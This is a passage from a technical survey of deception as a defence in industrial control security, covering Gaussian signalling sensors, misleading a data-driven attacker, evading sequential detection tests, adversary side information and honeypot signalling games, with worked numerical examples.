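The 2018 paper tests the design in a 100-step simulation of a process with eight state variables and two commands. The operator cares about the first four variables. One adversary tries to hold the last two at its own targets, and the other does the same with the last four. Both also keep their commands close to the honest ones to avoid setting off a detector.

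There is a 70% probability that no intruder ever takes over the controller. The remaining 30% is divided equally among twelve kinds of intrusion, which differ in who intrudes, when they start and whether the operator detects them. The count stops at detection, because the operator can then change the sensor outputs.

Sayin and Başar compare ordinary sensors, which report the full state, with sensors they designed for these probabilities. They repeat the comparison with a defender who doesn't know about the second adversary and assumes an 85% chance of no intrusion.

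| Operator's cost | Ordinary sensors | Designed sensors | Designed with wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mildest intrusion | 10.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Worst intrusion | 104.3 | 66.2 | 80.0 |
| Average over the twelve intrusions | 40.7 | 23.0 | 26.9 |
| Average over everything | 12.2 | 7.0 | 8.1 |

With no sensor output at all, the average cost was 821.2. Withholding the output from an intruder this way also withholds it from the operator, which is far worse than anything the two adversaries did.

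The designed sensors reduced the harm from every kind of intrusion by between 36% and 82%. They degraded normal operation very little because the plant has only two commands, so the honest controller needs only two weighted sums of the eight quantities. The designed signals carried just two independent numbers at every step but the last, which is the eight-dimensional version of sending t alone.

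Deceptive sensor signals cannot prevent all of the damage. An adversary who wants a tank's level to average 20 centimetres too high can add a constant input without looking at any reading. The signals affect only how the adversary responds to changes in the system's state.

The wrong beliefs did little harm. They raised the cost of intrusions by the unforeseen adversary by 20% to 35%, but that cost was still lower than with ordinary sensors. This was a mild test, though, because the unforeseen adversary interferes with the same two quantities as the expected one, plus two more. An unforeseen adversary with entirely different aims might do much better.

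The simulations cover one small system. Sayin and Başar drew its matrices at random and scaled A down to a tenth to keep the computation stable, so old disturbances probably fade quickly. They also multiplied the covariance of the disturbances by ten, because sensors matter more when there is more noise. The costs leave out the constant term for the disturbances, so the reduction of about 40% applies only to the part of the cost that signals and adversaries can change. The simulations show that the method can work, but the reduction in a real plant could be quite different.

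### Adversaries with unknown objectives

A defender who can list the possible adversary types and give each a probability faces the same problem as before, and averages the matrices V over the types just as for the honest controller and the intruder. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) makes the same point about persuasion in general, that the standard model applies when the sender has probabilities for the receiver's objectives.

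Often nobody can supply the probabilities. In the 2019 paper on robust sensors, Sayin and Başar therefore design for the worst case. The defender knows the list of types, which includes the honest controller, and picks the rule whose highest cost over the list is as low as possible:

minimise over H the largest, over types ω, of ξ_ω + Σ Tr(H(k) Ξ_ω(k)).

Here ξ_ω is the operator's cost if type ω is in control and the signals reveal nothing, and the matrices Ξ_ω(k) describe how revealing the state changes that cost. Letting an opponent choose a probability mixture of types gives the same value, since an average cannot exceed its largest term.

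The defender computes the rule by solving one semidefinite programme for each type, with the constraint that this type does the most damage. The programme with the lowest result gives the design.

#### When noise helps

In a small example, the operator wants the valve to match x, a Gaussian quantity with a variance of 1. One adversary wants the valve at x + 1, which would keep the tank steadily too full. Another wants it at −x, which would double every deviation. If the signal reveals a fraction T of the variance of x, the operator's mean squared error is 1 − T with the honest controller, 2 − T with the first adversary and 1 + 3T with the second.

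| Sensor output | Honest controller | Adversary aiming at x + 1 | Adversary aiming at −x | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x exactly | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x plus noise of variance 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Against a single known type, the defender would again reveal either everything or nothing, because the cost is linear in T. With two possible types, the worst-case cost is the higher of two lines, and it is lowest where they cross, at T = 0.25. The sensor must add noise to reveal exactly a quarter of the variance.

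The example also shows why a mixture of adversary types can be worse for the defender than any single type. A defender who knows which type it faces can hold the cost to 1, by revealing x to the first or hiding it from the second. If the first type has probability 3/4 and the second 1/4, the average cost is 1.75 whatever T is, because any change to T that lowers the cost against one type raises it against the other.

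The noise makes up for the limits of linear rules. Sayin and Başar point out that a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies some noise-free rule can do equally well if the defender may use any rule. In the example, a sensor that reports only whether x is more than 1.56 standard deviations above its mean also reveals a quarter of the variance. But an adversary in a control loop can probe a threshold sensor with its commands, so adding noise is safer there.

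#### The robust design in simulation

Sayin and Başar test the robust design over 10 steps, on a system with two state coordinates and two commands. The operator wants the state to follow a target that moves at random. Three types of adversary want the state to follow the target's mirror image, one in the first coordinate, one in the second and one in both. The first two types ignore the other coordinate. The table's rows are sensor designs, and its columns show who is in control.

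| Sensors designed for | Honest controller | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Both | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 43.03 | 323.70 | 354.02 | 352.65 | 354.02 |
| The adversary interested in both | 106.26 | 202.40 | 224.77 | 137.71 | 224.77 |
| All four possibilities | 81.17 | 199.46 | 199.46 | 166.68 | 199.46 |

The robust design cuts the worst-case cost by 44% and does nearly as well as sensors designed for a known type of adversary. Those sensors give a cost of 191.12 against the first type, 185.63 against the second and 137.71 against the third. The robust design's worst-case cost of 199.46 is higher than all three, so here too the mixture is harder to defend against than any one type.

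The adversary with the widest aims is the easiest to prepare for, probably because it acts on both coordinates and so responds to signals about both. An adversary that ignores one coordinate has no reason to correct it, whatever signal it receives.

### What the defence costs in normal operation

The robust sensors nearly double the cost when no intruder is in control, from 43.03 to 81.17. Whether they are worth using depends mainly on how often an intruder is in control.

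In the table, the robust sensors raise the cost by about 38 when there is no attack and lower it by 124, 155 or 186 when there is one, depending on the type of adversary. Their average cost is therefore lower only if an adversary is in control in at least 17% to 24% of the runs, again depending on the type. Few operators would estimate the figure that high for a plant with no known intrusion.

The sensors from 2018 break even at an intrusion rate of about half a per cent, because they add 0.1 to the cost of normal operation and save about 18 per intrusion. The two systems are different, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the methods, but some of the contrast comes from the design criterion. The 2018 design weights ordinary days by their probability, while the worst-case design ignores them as long as their cost is lower than that of the worst attack. In the robust simulation, adding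 the honest controller to a list that contained only the adversary interested in both coordinates changed nothing, and the cost of an ordinary day was 106.26 either way.

In the example with the two valve settings, if adversaries are in control 1% of the time, the operator's average loss is at most 0.04 with exact readings and about 0.76 with the worst-case sensor. Almost all of that 0.76 comes from days when nothing is wrong.

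A defender can avoid this without inventing probabilities by capping the damage from each type of adversary and choosing the rule that minimises the cost of normal operation under those caps. Because every cost is linear in H, this is still a semidefinite programme. Raising the caps gradually would show the operator how much normal performance is lost for each level of protection.

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* uses another possible criterion, regret, which is the gap between what a rule achieves and what the best rule would have achieved with full knowledge of the receiver. By this measure, the robust design does worst on ordinary days, when it loses 38 compared with sensors designed for no attack. Against the three adversaries, it loses only 8, 14 and 29 compared with sensors designed for each of them. Minimising the largest regret would therefore shift the design towards normal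 operation.

The robust design is less worthwhile when measurements are poor. Sayin and Başar repeat the simulation with a sensor that measures only the sum of the two state coordinates, and measures both that sum and the target with noise. The robust design now has a control cost of 185.48 in normal operation, against 112.39 for sensors designed for no attack, and lowers the worst case from 403.09 to 210.00. The break-even rate of intrusion rises to between 27% and 39%. For an unprepared operator, however, an attack on the second coordinate leads to a lower control cost than with exact sensors, 324.82 compared with 354.02, because the adversary also sees less.

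In the model by Kim and colleagues, the defender has to leave its own best path to mislead the adversary. It minimises its usual control cost together with a statistic that measures how easily the adversary's test could detect the disturbances, so more misleading paths have a higher control cost.

In their 2017 paper, Sayin and Başar also point out that attacks take resources, so a defence that reduces the damage makes attacks less worthwhile and therefore less likely. If so, the benefit is larger than in the simulations, which hold the probability of intrusion fixed. But an attacker weighs those resources against its own gain, which differs from the operator's loss. In the z and t example, the intruder can reduce its squared error from 1 to 0 with ordinary sensors, but only to 0.93 with the best blend for a 30% chance of intrusion, which should discourage attacks. The blend that is best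 when intrusion is certain lets the intruder reduce its error to 0.72, so it discourages attacks less, even though it protects the operator better once the intruder is inside.

The defender can also limit how long its sensors withhold information. Sayin and Başar suggest changing the rule after a detection. If the operator has regained control, the sensors can report everything again. If the intruder is still there, the defender knows its type and can use the rule designed for that type. A plant could also use ordinary sensors in quiet periods and switch to the designed ones during an alert. The adversary would have to know both rules and when each applies, or it would misread the signals in ways the calculation does not cover.

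### Learning the objective from repeated attacks

A defender that faces many intruders can learn from experience instead of relying on a list of types. *Learning How to Strategically Disclose Information* studies this for a Gaussian state and quadratic costs. In each round, the defender commits to a signalling rule, a new state is drawn at random, and an adversary of unknown type sees the signal and acts. The sequence of types can be the worst possible for the defender, but it is fixed before the first round. The measure of performance is again regret, here the defender's total cost minus the total cost of the best single rule in hindsight.

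The learning method is simple if the defender finds out the adversary's objective after each round. The defender calculates which small change in H would have lowered its cost against that adversary, makes the change, and moves H back inside the allowed bounds if necessary. After T rounds the regret is at most on the order of √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

No method can improve on √T here, as an example from the paper shows. Each adversary is equally likely to want the valve at x, as the operator does, or at 2.41x. Revealing x lowers the operator's cost by 1 with the first kind and raises it by 1 with the second. Since the defender cannot predict which kind will come next, no rule gains anything on average. The best rule in hindsight exploits whichever kind came up more often, and its gain grows as √T, from about 4 over 100 rounds to about 40 over 10,000.

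A defender who adjusts in small steps can lose much less than one who copies whichever rule would have done best so far. Suppose the two kinds of adversary alternate, the overcorrecting one first, and the copying defender reveals x when there is a tie. This defender reveals x every time the overcorrecting adversary arrives and hides it every time the other does, so it loses 50 over 100 rounds, while always hiding x would have lost nothing. A defender who starts by revealing half of the variance and moves by a tenth after each round loses only 5. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs sequences of this kind for games in which a defender commits to a way of protecting several targets. In those sequences, a defender who relies on past frequencies keeps losing at a constant rate.

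If the defender sees only its own cost and never learns the adversary's objective, it has to try random variations of H and infer from the costs which direction is better. The regret bound then rises to the order of T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 per round instead of 0.01. These trials also require the defender to reveal something about x. If the sensor hides x completely, an adversary who wants x and one who wants 2.41x both leave the valve alone, so the defender cannot learn which one it faces.

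With a cost on informative signals, the regret grows as the logarithm of T. This guarantee is weak for short contests because the constants in the proof are very large. For three state quantities with a variance of 1 and an equal weight on the signalling cost, the factor multiplying the logarithm is more than 50,000 times the square of the cost's maximum slope. The simulations gave better results. Over 100 rounds with three quantities, the average regret fell towards zero, and it fell faster with the signalling cost than without it. However, the adversaries' objectives were drawn at random from a fixed range, which is an easier test than an adversarially chosen sequence.

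Defenders can learn even when they know less at the start. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024), the sender knows neither the receiver's payoffs nor how likely each state is, yet its regret over T rounds grows only as √T, the best possible rate. That model has a finite number of states and actions, and for such models there is probably no efficient method of finding the best rule when there are many states. In the Gaussian model, the work per update grows only as the cube of the number of quantities.

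*Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (2025) takes a different approach, in which a leader chooses its movements to provoke reactions that reveal a hostile follower's objective. The follower randomises its response, which helps to conceal that objective. The leader infers the objective only after watching the whole encounter, so what it learns is useful for the next one.

All these methods need many rounds, but serious intrusions into any one plant are rare. A company with hundreds of similar pumping stations, or one that faces a steady stream of minor intruders, might see enough intrusions. A single long intrusion also contains many steps, but the guarantees do not cover it because they assume a fresh state in every round, whereas the level of a tank depends on what the intruder did a minute ago.

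## Adversaries that learn, test or have other sources

The adversary in the Gaussian game knows how the plant behaves and what signalling rule the defender uses, but sees only the defender's signals. Few real intruders fit that description. Some have no model of the plant and must learn one from data. Others suspect deception and look for evidence of it, or have their own sensor. Each kind calls for a different design, which requires the defender to know different things.

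### Spoiling the data of an adversary who learns

An intruder who controls an actuator but has no model of the plant cannot calculate the best attack, but can record the state, try commands and work out an attack from the results. Control engineers have developed methods that do this for legitimate purposes, and an intruder can use them too. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who interferes with this learning.

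Their model runs in continuous time. Let x be the plant's deviation from normal and ẋ the rate at which it changes. Then

ẋ = A x + B_a a,

where a is the adversary's command and B_a describes how it acts on the plant. A describes the plant together with its ordinary controller, which makes deviations die out if nobody interferes. The adversary sets a = Kx, a command proportional to the deviation, and looks for the gain K that maximises

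∫ (x′Q x − a′R a) dt.

The first term rewards large deviations, and the second penalizes large commands, so a high R means a cautious adversary. Anyone who knows A and B_a can find the best gain, K*, by solving a standard matrix equation. The adversary does not know A, so it has to collect data.

While it does so, the defender adds a feedback of its own, u = Λx, through its actuators. For the time being the plant follows

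ẋ = (A + B_u Λ) x + B_a a.

The adversary's readings are all genuine, because the plant really behaves this way. Any method that correctly learns the best attack therefore ends at the same gain, K_u(Λ), which is the best attack on the altered plant. The defender can predict K_u(Λ) without any data, and without knowing which method the adversary uses, by replacing A with A + B_uΛ in the adversary's equation.

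The defender then picks a harmless gain K̄, often zero, and chooses Λ to minimise

‖K_u(Λ) − K̄‖² + Tr(Λ′ΓΛ).

The first term is the distance between the attack the adversary will learn and the one the defender wants it to learn. The second term penalises strong feedback, which would disturb normal operation, and Γ sets the size of the penalty.

Fotiadis and colleagues work through a plant with a single state variable, where A = −1 and B_u, B_a and Q all equal 1. Left alone, deviations fade at a rate of 1. An attack with gain K slows this to 1 − K, and a gain above 1 makes deviations grow without limit. If R is below 1, the adversary's payoff has no upper bound and its best attack destabilises the plant. Take R = 0.5, and suppose the defender wants the adversary to learn a gain of 0.2. The adversary's equation for the altered plant is

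2(Λ − 1)P + 1 + P²/R = 0, with K = P/R.

A gain of 0.2 means P = 0.1, which gives Λ = −4.1. With this extra damping, deviations fade about five times as fast as before, so an adversary whose objective penalises its commands chooses only small ones. If the defender switches the feedback off and the adversary attacks with its gain of 0.2, deviations still fade, at a rate of 0.8. The total squared deviation is 25% larger than with no attack, instead of infinite.

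#### Keeping the plant stable

The extra feedback could itself destabilise the plant, but Fotiadis and colleagues prove that the problem has a best solution, and that the plant stays stable under both the feedback and the learned attack, if the target gain is close enough to K*. The permitted distance grows with the penalty on strong feedback, up to a limit that depends on how strongly the adversary's commands move the state.

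This condition is sufficient but often far stricter than necessary. The example above violates it, since K* does not exist there and the penalty is zero. The important requirement in practice is that the target be milder than the real attack. If the target is zero and the defender's actuators can push the plant in every direction the adversary's can, a best solution exists whenever the penalty is small enough.

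The equations for Λ have no simple solution, so the defender finds it by repeated adjustment. In each round it calculates what the adversary would learn, finds the small change in Λ that would lower the objective, and makes part of that change. If a stricter version of the condition holds and the steps are small, the objective never rises and the procedure converges. It is guaranteed to converge to a minimum only if the penalty is large enough.

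#### The aircraft simulation

The test case is a linear model of the ADMIRE benchmark aircraft, with five state variables and seven actuators. The adversary controls two of the actuators, and the defender wants it to learn a gain of zero. With Q equal to the identity and R to 0.6 times the identity, the procedure settled after about 3,500 rounds. Nine of the ten numbers in the adversary's gain were between 0.5% and 27% of their true optimal values, and the tenth was at 94%. Two published learning methods, only one of which needs to know B_a, both converged to the gain the defender had predicted.

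The results for damage are less dramatic. The table gives the total squared deviation over time, in thousandths, for adversaries with different degrees of caution.

| R | Without deception | With deception | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unlimited | 7.95 | – |
| 0.4 | 22.84 | 7.92 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 8.23 | 7.91 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 8.06 | 7.91 | 2% |

At R = 0.6, deception makes the attack much smaller but reduces the deviations by only 4%, because such a cautious adversary does little harm even without deception. The defence is valuable against reckless adversaries. At R = 0.1, where the best attack would destabilise the aircraft, the deceived adversary learned an attack that left the aircraft stable.

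The defender must also guess the adversary's objective. In one test, the defender designed the feedback for R = 0.6, but the real adversary had weights of 5 on deviations and 2 on commands. Only the ratio of the weights affects the gain, so this adversary was equivalent to one with R = 0.4, which is more aggressive than assumed. All ten numbers in its learned gain were still at most about a quarter of their size without deception. Fotiadis and colleagues also prove that, when the target gain is zero, a design for one adversary does at least as well against any adversary who cares less about damage and more about effort. A defender in doubt should therefore assume an aggressive adversary.

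The defender must know when the adversary is learning, which is harder than working out the mathematics. If it could keep the extra damping on permanently, it would not need deception, because deviations in the single-variable example would then fade at a rate of 4.9 even under attack. Deception lets the defender use the damping only while the adversary collects data, but an intruder who stays for five years, as the Dragonfly group allegedly did, could collect data at any time.

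### Deceiving an adversary who tests for deception

The adversary studied by Kim and colleagues, who checks the defender's path for a known pattern of deceptive movement, uses the sequential probability ratio test, a method devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each observation, it computes

L_t = (probability of the path so far if there is deception) / (probability of the path so far if there is none).

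If L_t rises to an upper threshold U, the adversary concludes that the defender is deceiving it. If L_t falls to a lower threshold, it concludes that there is no deception. Between the two thresholds, it waits for another observation. To keep the chance of a false accusation below a and the chance of missing real deception below b, the adversary sets U to (1 − b)/a and the lower threshold to b/(1 − a). With a and b both at 1%, it decides only once the path is at least 99 times as probable under one explanation as under the other. No test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

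The defender minimises

(cost of its normal task) − λ E[log L_T],

where T is the last step and λ is the intensity of deception. The subtracted term rewards paths that look like the deceptive pattern, so a larger λ means more deception. It also means more evidence for the adversary, because L is the very quantity that the adversary calculates. Nothing in this objective makes the deception stealthy. The defender achieves stealth separately, by looking for the largest λ at which the chance that L_t is above U stays below a chosen limit at every step.

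#### How much deception goes unnoticed

In the tank with random disturbances of about 2 centimetres a minute, suppose the adversary suspects that the defender is secretly adding 1 centimetre of water a minute. If the level rises in one minute by e centimetres more than the adversary's commands explain, log L changes by e/4 − 1/8. On average, log L therefore rises by 0.125 a minute if the defender adds 1 centimetre, stays level if the defender adds half a centimetre, and falls if the defender adds less. The table gives approximate results with both error rates at 1%.

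| Water the defender really adds per minute | Chance of detection if the adversary tests for 1 cm | Average length of a test for the real amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 99% | 36 minutes |
| 0.5 cm | 50% | 2.4 hours |
| 0.2 cm | 6% | 15 hours |
| 0.1 cm | 2.5% | 60 hours |

A defender who uses less than half the strength the adversary suspects will usually convince the adversary that nothing is wrong. This also holds in the model of Kim and colleagues, because their adversary tests for the full pattern while the defender uses a weaker version. They describe the adversary as knowing the strategy completely, but an adversary who also knew the intensity would test for the weaker version and eventually find it, as the last column shows. Halving the deception makes that test four times as long, so it delays detection by a fully informed adversary but doesn't prevent it. The delay may be enough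 for a vehicle on a short trip, but not for a plant with an intruder who stays in the system.

In their simulation, an object moves for 20 steps with a random disturbance at each step. Its task is to keep to a planned speed, regardless of its position. The deception adds shifts in position, so it interferes little with the task. Similarly, a sensor can withhold information that the honest controller does not need. The intensity of the deception ranges from 0 to 0.5, and at 0.5 the object follows the deceptive pattern fully.

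At λ = 0.04, the estimated chance of detection was below 2% at each step, based on 20,000 simulated paths. In a separate comparison using one set of random disturbances, the adversary detected the deception at λ = 0.2 and above but not at 0.1. The cost of the normal task rose with λ, but only modestly at intensities that went undetected.

Kim and colleagues also derive a formula that bounds the chance of detection without simulation. At λ = 0.04 it guarantees only that the chance is below 90%, because the proof treats two related sources of variation separately and adds their worst cases. A defender who needs a proven guarantee would have to use much less deception. The 2% also applies to each step, so the chance of detection at some point in the 20 steps is somewhat higher. It still appears to be low, since L stayed below the threshold throughout almost all of 500 further paths.

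The simulations measure whether the adversary notices the deception, not whether the deception harms it. Kim and colleagues leave for later work how the deception affects the inferences an adversary could draw from the path about the defender's destination or priorities. With a small λ, the path stays close to the honest one, so an adversary that trusts it may be only slightly misled.

### When the adversary has readings of its own

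Even when a defender controls the plant's sensors, an intruder may have other sources of information, such as a compromised raw sensor, an instrument clipped to a pipe or a bribed employee. Sayin and Başar list adversaries with such side information among the open problems for their framework.

Side information, such as readings from the adversary's own instrument, sets a minimum on what the adversary knows. It limits the defender just as a second sender's signals would, by raising the lower bound on the estimate covariance H.

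Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *On the Role of Side Information In Strategic Communication*, solve the game by subtracting from each quantity the part that the adversary can predict from its private reading. In the Gaussian case, what remains is independent of the reading, so the defender can play the original game with the remainders.

#### A worked example

In the earlier z and t example, both quantities have variance 1, the adversary wants the valve to match z, and the operator wants it to match t. If the adversary has no private reading, the operator's best signal is 0.526z + 0.851t, which gives a mean squared error of 0.382 between the valve setting and t.

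Now give the adversary a gauge that reads z with an error variance of 1.

1. From the gauge alone, the adversary estimates z at half the reading. This estimate has a variance of 0.5, and the part of z that it misses also has a variance of 0.5.
2. If the operator sends nothing, the valve follows the gauge. The operator's cost is 1 for failing to match t plus 0.5 for the valve's unwanted movements, or 1.5.
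3. The operator plays the original game with the missing half of z and the whole of t. The rescaled matrix is W = [[0.5, −0.707], [−0.707, 0]], and its eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5.
4. The negative eigenvalue is the most that a signal can save, so the lowest possible cost is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.
5. The signal that achieves it is z + t.

With its best signal, the operator can now only bring its cost back to what it would be if the adversary knew nothing. The signal also contains relatively more of z than before, because the adversary already knows a lot about z and follows the signal only if it adds enough to that knowledge.

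The operator needs to know what the adversary's gauge measures and how accurately, but does not need to see its reading. Akyol and colleagues prove that seeing the reading would help neither side, because the adversary could undo anything the operator did with it. This result depends on the signal having unlimited power. If its power is limited and it travels over a noisy channel, both sides can benefit when the operator sees the reading.

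The table extends the example to other instruments. Its last column shows what happens if the operator doesn't know about the instrument and keeps sending 0.526z + 0.851t.

| Adversary's own reading | Cost if the operator is silent | Cost with the best signal | Cost with the old signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| z, with error variance 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.06 |
| z exactly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
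| t, with error variance 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| t exactly | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A private reading of t defeats the old signal, even though the adversary has no interest in t itself. The signal protects z only by mixing it with t, so an adversary who knows t can subtract it and recover z exactly. The operator's cost is then twice what it would be if no signal were sent. Before sending a mixture, a defender should therefore ask who else might measure the harmless part of it.

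A defender who doesn't know about the instrument can't avoid this risk by switching to another signal that is equally good in the basic game. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2015) prove in *Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as a Hierarchical Game* that the best rule in that game is unique, apart from changes of label such as sending twice the number.

#### An informant at the plant

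Side information can do more damage when the adversary chooses between two actions, because the best rule then leaves it exactly indifferent between them. In the earlier example, the plant is exposed on 60 days out of 100, and the adversary attacks if it thinks exposure is more likely than not. Suppose an employee tells the adversary each morning whether the plant is exposed, and is right 70% of the time in either state.

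| Defender's rule | Successful attacks in 100 days, no informant | With the informant |
|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | 60 | 42 |
| Always reports the truth | 60 | 60 |
| Reports "protected" on every protected day and two thirds of the exposed days | 20 | 48 |
| Best rule against the informant | – | 37 |

If the defender reports nothing, the adversary now attacks only when the informant says "exposed", so it has fewer successes but far fewer failures. The two-thirds rule, the best possible without an informant, is now worse for the defender than reporting nothing. After a "protected" report the adversary is undecided, so it follows the informant and succeeds on 28 of the 40 days that the rule was supposed to hide.

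The defender's best rule depends on two tipping points in the adversary's belief that the plant is exposed. If the defender's report leaves that belief at 30% or lower, the adversary stays away whatever the informant says. Between 30% and 70% it follows the informant, and above 70% it always attacks. The best rule produces a belief of 30% on 25 days and 70% on the other 75. Compared with silence, this prevents about 5 successful attacks, whereas the best rule against an adversary with no informant prevents 40.

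A defender who does not know how good the adversary's informant is can find out by watching the adversary. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study a sender who faces a receiver with two possible actions and a private source of unknown quality. In each round, the sender announces a signalling rule, observes the state, sends a signal and sees the receiver's action, but never sees the receiver's private signal.

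At the plant, the defender would vary the belief that its reports produce and record how often the adversary attacks. When the belief passes 30%, the adversary goes from never attacking to attacking on 70% of exposed days and 30% of protected days. At 70%, it starts attacking every day. The size of each jump shows how often the informant gives a particular message in each state, and the belief at which the jump occurs shows how much weight the adversary gives that message. The defender would find the jumps by repeatedly halving the range in which they could lie, then commit to a rule that keeps the adversary's beliefs a safe distance from them.

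Over T rounds, the sender's regret, compared with a sender who knew the private source from the start, is at most on the order of T^(3/4). This guarantee is weak at realistic scales. With two states, two private messages and the plant's payoffs, the bound on the average loss takes about 25 million rounds to fall to 0.1 per round, ignoring logarithmic factors and fixed constants. The method may do much better than its bound, but a defender can't count on that. The number of rounds needed grows moderately with the number of states and private messages, while the time to compute the final rule grows exponentially.

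Vurankaya and Topcu point out that learning is possible here because the sender sees the state, which is related to what the private source reports. In a related class of games, where a leader sees only the actions of a follower of unknown type, learning is impossible in general. Their method also requires the private source to stay the same, so the defender would have to start learning again if the adversary changed informants or installed a better instrument.

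### What the defender must know, and what discovery costs

The models differ in what they demand of the defender and in how much they depend on the adversary's ignorance.

| Defence | What the defender must know | What the adversary knows about the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Committed Gaussian signal (Sayin and Başar) | The plant, and the adversary's objective or a list of possible ones | The exact rule |
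| The same signal against a private reading (Akyol and colleagues) | Also what the instrument measures and how accurately | The exact rule |
| Rule learned from the adversary's actions (Vurankaya and Topcu) | Both sides' payoffs, the odds of each state, the number of private messages, and afterwards the state and action in each round | The exact rule in each round |
| Extra feedback during learning (Fotiadis and colleagues) | The plant, the adversary's actuators and objective, and when it is learning | Nothing |
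| Disguised path (Kim and colleagues) | The size of the disturbances and the error rates of the adversary's test | The pattern, but not whether or how strongly the defender uses it |

Discovery does not affect the first three defences, because the adversary already knows the rule and has allowed for it. The other two depend on a false belief that the adversary could correct.

An adversary deceived by extra feedback may learn enough from its first attack to correct its mistake. In the single-variable example, the adversary learned its gain of 0.2 on a plant where deviations halve about every 0.14 time units under the attack. Once the defender has switched off the feedback, they halve about every 0.87 time units under the same attack. Intruders who want a specific effect have to check whether their attack works as planned, and an adversary who does so will see that the plant has changed. If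 it then learns again from the new data, it will find the destabilising attack.

An adversary who knows Λ and B_u doesn't need new data. It can subtract the feedback of −4.1 from its estimate of the altered plant, −5.1, to recover the true value, −1. The defence therefore delays the adversary and provokes a mild attack that may expose it. The defender can prolong the effect by keeping the feedback on until it has removed the intruder, though this disturbs normal operation. The defender should also check its own learning, because Fotiadis and colleagues show that an attacker can use the same equations to mislead an operator who learns a controller from data.

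An adversary who detects a disguised path stops trusting it. The defender then loses the deception's effect and the resources spent on it, but the adversary still lacks a correct picture and has reason to look for other evidence. Wrongly judging a genuine path to be deceptive also helps the defender, because the adversary discards good data. The adversary is misled when it accepts a corrupted path as genuine. An adversary who keeps some doubt about every path is therefore harder to mislead than the one in the model.

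An adversary who discovers a deception can also learn that the defender has noticed the intrusion. If the defender switches on extra feedback only when it suspects an intrusion, an intruder who detects the change can infer this and may leave, hide better or strike at once. A decoy that looks fake carries the same risk. Sensors that always follow a committed rule do not give this warning, because they send the same kind of signal whether or not anyone has broken in.

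## Decoys and tests with real attackers

The Gaussian models suit an adversary who wants to know a quantity, such as the level in a tank. An intruder exploring a plant's network usually wants to know simpler things first, such as whether a controller is real, whether anyone is watching a machine, and where the important machine is. The hidden state then has only a few possible values, and the defender's usual tool is a decoy computer or controller, called a honeypot. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a honeypot, so any activity on it points to an intruder.

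### How many decoys make an attack unprofitable

Carroll and Grosu modelled decoys as a signalling game in *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (2011). Each system on a network is randomly either real or a decoy, in proportions that both sides know. The defender knows which systems are real and decides how to present each one. The adversary sees the presentation and then attacks or withdraws. The defender can disguise a decoy as a real system, and can also disguise a real system as a decoy so that an adversary who fears decoys leaves it alone.

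Here the defender makes no commitment, and the adversary knows that the defender can change the presentation at will. The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, of which there are three kinds. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary also uses Bayes' rule to derive its beliefs from the defender's strategy.

- In a separating equilibrium, the defender presents real systems and decoys differently, so the adversary learns the truth.
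- In a pooling equilibrium, the defender presents both in the same way, so the adversary learns nothing from the presentation.
- In a partially separating (or mixed) equilibrium, the defender randomises, and the adversary learns something but remains unsure.

Pawlick and colleagues explain in their survey that the decoy game has no separating equilibrium, because the defender never wants the adversary to know whether a system is real or a decoy. If real systems always looked real, the adversary would attack only those, and the defender would gain by making real systems look like decoys and decoys look real.

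Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, solve a version with the following payoffs per system.

| System | Adversary attacks | Adversary withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Adversary +15, defender −10 | Adversary 0, defender +1 |
| Decoy | Adversary −22, defender +5 | Adversary 0, defender 0 |

The defender gains from an attack on a decoy because it can watch the adversary's methods. If a share p of the systems are decoys and the presentation reveals nothing, attacking pays when

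15 (1 − p) > 22 p,

that is, when p is below 15/37, or about 40.5%.

Suppose a network has 60 real systems, and an adversary gains 15 from attacking each one and loses 22 on each decoy. With 40 decoys, an adversary who attacks everything earns 60 × 15 − 40 × 22 = 20, so it attacks, and the defender's payoff is −400. With 41 decoys the adversary would lose 2, so it withdraws, and the defender's payoff rises to +60. Further decoys don't add to the deterrence. But the defender has to guess how much the adversary values a real system. If the gain is 20 instead of 15, the defender needs 55 decoys, and 41 would leave every real system under attack.

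A defender with too few decoys can still protect some of its systems if it can commit to a rule for presenting real systems and decoys, as in Bayesian persuasion. Suppose it has 60 real systems and 30 decoys, and the adversary gains 15 from attacking a real system and loses 22 from attacking a decoy. The defender labels all the decoys and 44 real systems A, and the other 16 real systems B. Attacking the A group would earn the adversary 44 × 15 − 30 × 22 = 0, so it attacks only the B group. Without labels, it would have compromised all 60 real systems.

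### When a decoy gives itself away

Intruders test for decoys. Pawlick and Zhu describe a commercial program, Honeypot Hunter, which checks whether a server really passes on a connection or only pretends to. Another test measures timing, because many decoys run on virtual machines, where certain processor instructions take longer than on real hardware. An intruder can also test a decoy controller in a plant by opening its valve and checking whether the reported level responds as real water would.

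*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds such a test to the game. Because real systems are normally busy and decoys quiet, the defender can disguise a decoy by simulating traffic and mouse movements, or disguise a real system by restricting its use so that it looks idle. A detector then raises an alarm with probability β if the appearance is false and α if it is true. In the paper's numerical example, β is 0.9 and α is 0.3, and the adversary's gains and losses are again 15 and 22.

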